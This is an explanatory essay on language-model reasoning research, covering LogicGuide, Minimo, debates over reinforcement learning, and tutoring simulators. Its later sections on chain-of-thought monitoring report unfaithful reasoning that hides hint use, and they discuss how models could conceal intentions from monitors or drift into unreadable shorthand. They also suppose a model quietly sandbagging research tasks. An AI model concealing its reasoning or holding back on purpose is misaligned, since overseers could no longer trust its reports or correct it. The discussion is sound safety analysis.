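Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, addressed this with LogicGuide, which constrains the model's reasoning. The model first translates a problem's assumptions into formal statements. Whenever it writes a marker that opens an inference, a logic program lists everything that follows from those statements in one step, and the model has to choose from the list. Outside these passages it writes ordinary English. It can still mistranslate a sentence or make valid inferences that lead nowhere, but it cannot make an invalid one. Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of their solutions.

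The researchers then ran two rounds of STaR on true/false logic problems with LLaMA 13B, an early open model from Meta. Plain STaR didn't meaningfully improve the model, a milder failure than the collapse into gibberish that Goodman described in the talk. With LogicGuide, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% after one round. The model still sometimes made a few valid inferences and then guessed, so the researchers kept only the attempts that formally proved their answer. Accuracy then reached up to 86%.

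Some of the benefit carried over to problems that are hard to formalise. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions from law and business school admission tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 52.5% correctly. After fine-tuning on 120 of its own correct solutions to simpler logic problems, it scored 58.3% when those solutions had been written without LogicGuide and 65% when they had been written with LogicGuide. It did not use the tool on ReClor in either case.

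Poesia and colleagues also used LogicGuide to study belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Suppose some librarians are happy and some happy people are healthy. This doesn't prove that any librarian is healthy, because the happy people who are healthy may all have other jobs. Many people accept the argument anyway because they already believe the conclusion, and language models have the same weakness.

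The test asked models whether such arguments were valid. In one group the conclusions agreed with common sense, in another they contradicted it, and in a third they were about invented things. Without the tool, the models called most of the believable arguments valid whether or not they were, and so scored close to chance. With the tool, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly perfect in all three groups. LLaMA 13B reached only 60% to 77%, often because it mistranslated the premises.

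On a separate set of problems with deliberately false premises, a little of the bias remained even with LogicGuide. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, was a sheep, but then wrote that this contradicted Sam being a snake and abandoned the question.

### A supply of problems

The logic problems came from existing collections. A model that keeps improving will eventually exhaust those, and Goodman said in the talk that his group had found it extremely hard to get enough theorems written by people. He contrasted mathematics with Go, which a program can learn by playing against itself. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but each theorem is a new starting position that someone has to supply.

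Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, had the system supply its own. Their program, Minimo, starts with a randomly initialised transformer and the axioms of one field, which can be logic, arithmetic or group theory. It sees no human proofs. The same network plays two roles in a loop:

1. As conjecturer, it writes 200 statements. A set of grammatical rules ensures that they are well formed, though not that they are true.
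2. As prover, it searches for a proof of each one within a fixed budget.
3. The program rates each proved statement by how unlikely the current prover was to find the proof. The hardest 10% count as "hard" and the easiest 50% as "trivial".
4. The network trains on the proofs and on the rated statements, and the conjecturer then aims for "hard" ones.

As the prover gets better, statements that used to be hard become trivial, so the conjecturer has to keep proposing harder ones. But at the start the prover proves only 10% to 20% of the conjectures, which leaves little to learn from. The researchers therefore also had the system learn from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but along the way it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo stores that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without this step, the conjecturer eventually produced only easy statements.

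The system did get better during training. In group theory, the average proof of a conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. The prover also got better at theorems it had not trained on, though the tests were small, with 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches formal proof.

Minimo can't reuse the theorems it proves, so every proof has to start from the axioms. It also has no way to judge what is worth proving, and mostly makes conjectures harder by making them longer. The conjecture with the nine-step proof is, in effect, that multiplying the identity element by itself several times gives the identity element. Poesia and colleagues see the next steps as adding a growing library of results and some measure of which results are useful or interesting.

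### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

After describing how *Stream of Search* levelled off, Goodman said there "tends to be a limit to the exploration that models do intrinsically". He thought going further would take more aggressive exploration during training, but called this speculation.

The best-known evidence for such a limit came six months later, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method behind R1-Zero. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while with a large k, pass@k measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

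Average accuracy and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. With 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 92% chance of solving that problem at least once. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average accuracy rises from 1% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of thought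 for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, but does not add new reasoning. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

The measurements are convincing, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Failing 256 times does not show that a model could never succeed, and the claim that the trained models' reasoning was already likely under the original model rests partly on responses to two problems. The researchers also left open whether much longer training would change the result. Sharpening is also valuable in itself, since 256 attempts are of little use to someone who cannot tell which one is right.

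ProRL, a reply from 2025, takes the opposite view. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, summarises that view as the claim that models can discover genuinely new solutions if the tasks are novel and the training lasts long enough. The review also cites a proof that methods of this family cannot make progress if the model never produces a correct answer, which is the same problem that the zero in STaR's formula causes. It suggests that both sides may be right in different cases, because training sharpens what a model can already do but may also let it do something new near the limit of its ability.

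### Rewards at random

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, the reward may sometimes hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

They attribute this to the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can change the model. The limit affects likely and unlikely text differently, so random rewards don't cancel out and instead strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to write computer code as part of its reasoning, which helps it with mathematics. The share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

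Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward training on newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. However, Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, but notes that the gains largely vanished on a newer test and that other model families improved little or got worse.

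This is a reason to be cautious about any result that rests on Qwen and an old benchmark. The four-habits study also used Qwen, but on randomly generated puzzles, where memorised answers would help much less. Its main experiments also improved Llama. The two findings are consistent, because writing code is another habit that a model already has before training and that training strengthens.

### What later work found

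Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning both adds and removes abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training went on, problems it could no longer solve increasingly offset these gains. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's. Updates on problems with higher success rates could lower it.

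The losses are not inevitable. Bangera and Gupta (2026) found in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that pass@256 rose slightly during training, from 94.5% to 96.9%, while first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They still side with Yue and colleagues, since the model could solve nearly all the problems before training. That also left their test little room to reveal new abilities.

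*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two camps: "sharpening" and "new ability" can describe the same change. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

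Richer feedback can also help when exploration stalls. Zhang and colleagues found that a Qwen model stopped improving even with eight times as many training problems. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of the problems it had trained on. When told that its answer was wrong, it fixed only 7% of these, and adding the correct answer did not help. With a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o, it fixed 55%. The critique came from another model and could explain the right approach, so much of this gain is closer to teaching than to self-improvement.

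Goodman's speculation has therefore held up fairly well for the ordinary training he was describing. Models tend to stop exploring, and the choice of problems and feedback can shift the point where they stop.

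## How human-like is this reasoning, and can people oversee it?

Goodman's group describes language models in words that psychologists use for people, saying that the models backtrack, set subgoals and show belief bias. In his MIT talk, Goodman said there were "lots of fun arguments" to have about whether models think like people, but he did not declare that they do. He offered a comparison with flight, which he called "cringey and trite" but still liked.

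### Birds and aeroplanes

Jets fly without feathers, but before there were aeroplanes, someone who studied flight by looking at birds might well have concluded that feathers were essential. Goodman thinks the study of high-level thought was in a similar position, with humans as the only example, until language models provided a second. He suggests sorting the features of intelligent systems into three levels, as one could for things that fly.

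| Level | Example from flight |
|---|---|
| Universal principles | Lift and aerodynamics, which apply to birds and aeroplanes alike |
| Functional demands | Flapping, which lets a bird take off at low airspeed |
| Contingent facts | Keratin feathers, which birds owe to their evolutionary history |

People and models might share a trait because they face the same problem, even if they are built very differently. Flapping, for example, solves a problem that any slow-starting flyer has, not just birds. Aeroplanes don't take off slowly, so they don't need to flap.

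Goodman closed the talk with "I won't claim that I have identified the principles". His group's results suggest some tentative classifications, though he did not make them himself. The benefit of reasoning in steps may be a universal principle, because the theorem behind it applies to any good enough learner with local experience. Backtracking looks more like a functional demand, since only a system that has to search for an answer needs it. Belief bias is harder to classify, because every learner that relies on experience may favour believable conclusions, or models may have picked up the bias from people's writing. The comparison with flight is weakest here, because aeroplanes are not trained on data from birds.

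More data about people would help. Goodman said his lab was recording people thinking aloud as they played the game of 24, which is similar to Countdown. One person tried an approach, said "oops" and backed up, which Goodman considers typical of people working on hard problems. The recordings were incomplete, and he told his audience they would hear mostly about AI because behavioural data takes longer to collect.

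In *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review, Frank and Goodman set out a stricter way to learn about the mind from AI. They point out that current models are "stimulus computable", meaning they can work from much the same material as a person in an experiment. In the Ping-Pong study, by contrast, the researchers first had to translate the match results into a program. Frank and Goodman are most excited about training models on a human-sized amount of input and then probing them with careful experiments. A commercial language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so by their standard a chain of thought that sounds human is weak evidence about how people think.

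### Does the meaning of the steps matter?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and urge researchers to stop calling this text "thinking" or "reasoning". They prefer "intermediate tokens", and they say the four-habits study reads too much into them. One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek reported in R1's chains of thought. A person usually says "aha" after a change of mind, whereas the only change in a model that has just written "aha" is that it has one more token in its input.

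Their main evidence comes from transformers that Kambhampati's group trained on maze problems. Each problem came with its solution and a record of how A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, had searched for it. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step of the search records that the trained models wrote. Valid records were only loosely correlated with correct routes, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

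They then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search from a different maze. Accuracy stayed as high or even rose, and dipped only when the training set mixed correct and swapped records. Reinforcement learning further improved the accuracy of the models trained on swapped records, although hardly any of their search steps were valid. The researchers suspect that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of its meaning.

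The length of the reasoning was no better a guide. When a model trained on complicated mazes received a trivial one, with nothing around the start or the goal, it often wrote until it reached its length limit, though A* needs almost no work to solve such a maze. This matters for psychology too, because some cognitive scientists have compared the number of tokens a model writes with the effort people put into a problem. Others have objected to the comparison.

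The two camps disagree less than their argument over words suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues say that their main argument is not about whether the reasoning is human-like. They accept that intermediate tokens help the model, and they exempt research into how the tokens help. Gandhi and colleagues had found that Llama learned just as well from examples that reached wrong answers.

Their underlying disagreement is about whether the meaning of the steps helps produce the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues write that no theory causally connects the two, beyond the basic fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. That overlooks Prystawski and colleagues, who had such a theory for a very small world. The meaning of the steps mattered in that world, since irrelevant ones did not help, but apparently not in the mazes.

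The maze result shows that a model can do well after training on mismatched records, but a model trained on matching records might still use their content. The experiment also changed only the content of the records, since a swapped record is still an orderly record of a search. The four habits are largely a matter of form, and Llama gained nothing from blank or filler text. The maze result is therefore good evidence against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the answer, but much weaker evidence against the claim that search habits help.

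### Written for whom?

Goodman had already separated those two claims in the talk. If rationales are meant to convey the reasoning to people, he said, researchers should check that people can interpret them. If they are internal steps that a model uses to improve its own beliefs, there is "no particular reason" that people should be able to. He said STaR explored the second idea, and his group had not worried much that rationales might become unreadable to people.

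STaR's reward allows such drift, even though it never rewards reasoning for being unreadable. Suppose a model reasons in plain English half the time and in a private shorthand the other half, and answers correctly 60% of the time in English and 70% in shorthand. STaR checks only the answers, so shorthand makes up 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 54%, of the reasoning it keeps. If each newly trained model reproduces the mix it trained on, that share reaches about 82% after ten rounds.

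The numbers are invented, and two features of STaR probably limited the effect in practice, since its worked examples were readable and every round started again from the original model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had neither feature, and its chains of thought mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added curated, readable examples when it trained the finished R1. Kambhampati and colleagues report that this step lowered accuracy, and they see the drop as a reason to let models write whatever helps them.

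They also describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned smaller models on several kinds of intermediate text. R1's long, meandering chains gave the best accuracy, but people rated them the least interpretable. The text that people found easiest to follow did not produce comparable accuracy.

For listeners who did care about readability, Goodman recommended OpenAI's 2024 work on "prover-verifier games". OpenAI trained a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and people also found these solutions easier to check. This result does not settle whether a readable chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

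Readable intermediate text can even mislead people. In another experiment from Kambhampati's group, people judged answers they had no means of checking. Those who also saw the intermediate text, or a summary of it, trusted the answer more whether or not it was correct, and they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone.

### Reading the chain for warning signs

Faithfulness is how well a written chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet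 mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

The Anthropic researchers also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The model learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases, so someone reading its chains of thought would usually have seen an ordinary argument for the wrong answer.

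STaR's rationalization step uncomfortably resembles this, because it trained the model to write as if it had worked out an answer that the researchers had shown it. Anthropic did not study STaR, and nothing shows that this step made later models less faithful. But the step does show that a rationale can be useful for training even when it misrepresents where the answer came from.

A model can also easily conceal its use of a hint on a multiple-choice question, because it can take the answer without reasoning towards it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see more hope for oversight on harder tasks. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so on a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long division. A plan to do harm that needs many such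 steps would have to appear in the text, where a person or another model could notice it. Owain Evans, who had worked with Goodman on inferring preferences, is one of the paper's 41 authors.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity "fragile". Heavier reinforcement learning could push chains of thought away from readable language, as in the shorthand example. Developers could train models to write acceptable-looking chains, which might hide bad intentions without removing them. New designs might reason in numbers that never become text. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how well they can monitor each model and to consider the result when deciding how to train and release it.

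Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that this kind of monitoring may be illusory, and would rather have third parties verify the solutions. That is clearly better for a sum or a formal proof, and LogicGuide and Minimo rely on the same principle. It is harder to apply to open-ended work, where a result may be poor because the problem was difficult or because the model performed below its ability.

Suppose a model quietly held back on some research tasks. Checking individual results would not easily reveal this, since unfinished research looks much the same whatever the reason. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would also miss it if the model never wrote down that it was holding back. Developers might be more likely to notice if they compared the model's work on closely matched tasks.

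Both kinds of check are therefore worth having, but neither is enough. A suspicious passage in a chain of thought is a good reason to investigate, but a clean one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and weaker still if developers have trained the model to produce clean ones.

### Goodman's work on safety

STaR was research on capability, but Goodman has also worked directly on safety, including as part of his job at Google DeepMind. He also contributed to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The document divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. It had many contributors, so readers can infer little from it about which of these areas Goodman would put first.

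He also co-wrote *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) with Levine, Franklin and other colleagues. Contractualism is the view that an action is right if it fits an agreement that the affected people would accept under suitable conditions. An AI system can't negotiate before every decision, so the paper proposes that it use shortcuts to approximate the likely agreement, and spend more effort where accuracy matters more. For example, it might follow an established rule for a routine request, but work through the interests of everyone affected when a case is unusual and the stakes are high.

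The earlier problem of inferring what people want becomes harder under this proposal, because a system has to estimate what several people with different aims would agree to. If it misjudges them, it may confidently carry out an agreement that none of them would have made.

### Training against simulated people

The company Goodman co-founded, humans&, also depends on models of people. His co-founders include Eric Zelikman, the first author of STaR, and Georges Harik, a co-author of Quiet-STaR. The company's user simulator, Persimmon, is a model trained to behave like a person, so that other models can be trained or tested against it. In October 2026 the company introduced Ampersand, trained against Persimmon in what Goodman called "rich social simulation over long term outcomes".

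The appeal of this approach is easiest to see in teaching. If training rewards only the student's satisfaction with the next reply, a tutor may do best by giving away the answer. This is the doughnut problem again, because what pleases someone now may not serve them over time. A simulated student can continue the conversation, so training can reward later results, such as whether the student solves the next problem alone. But the tutor can learn only from the consequences the simulator produces, so if simulated students learn from being told the answer more readily than real ones do, training will teach the tutor to give answers away.

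Independent research suggests that the choice of simulator matters a lot. Researchers usually simulate a user by asking an assistant model to play one. Microsoft instead trained UserLM-8b to predict what users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compared the two methods by having GPT-4o help simulated users with coding and mathematics. GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time when an assistant model played the user and 57.4% of the time with UserLM-8b.

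Only the simulator had changed, so it accounts for the 17-point difference. In one example, the assistant role-playing as a user stated its request directly, which made the coding task easy. Being harder to work with doesn't by itself make a simulator more realistic, but the researchers also found that UserLM matched human behaviour better in other evaluations. An assistant trained only with the more cooperative simulated users could learn to depend on clear requests that many people never make.

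The company humans& reports testing whether its Persimmon simulator passes as human. On this test, Persimmon Ultra passed 48% of the time, a large improvement on the comparison figure of 18%. The company used a judge that played no part in the training, which is sensible because a simulator can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the judge it trains with.

Passing as human is still an imperfect measure of what training needs. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes live chats in which judges took GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a suitable persona, but much less often without one. A few instructions about manner made the model much more convincing, but they can't have taught it much about how people learn or change their minds. A simulated student might write exactly like a teenager and still be confused by different things. Similarly,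 a chain of thought can sound like a person thinking without working the same way.

Ampersand Tutor, the teaching version, scored 0.754 on the TutorMoments test, against a comparison score of 0.500. Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, built the test from one-to-one mathematics lessons in a US tutoring programme. Experienced teachers marked the moments when a tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to do more of the reasoning. The test replays a lesson up to one of these moments, and then the AI tutor takes over.

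Bowie, Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed TutorMoments, note that earlier tests often measured general good behaviour, such as not giving away answers, but not whether it suited the moment. TutorMoments better matches what a tutor has to judge. It was also developed outside humans&, so the company did not choose the lessons or mark the decisive moments.

After the tutor takes over, however, another language model plays the student. Ampersand learned from simulated people and was then tested on a simulated student from a different source. The score is reasonable evidence that it makes better teaching choices in such conversations, but humans& has not reported any outcomes with real users that show whether they learn more. A trial could compare students who use Ampersand Tutor with students who use an ordinary assistant, and test both groups some weeks later without AI.
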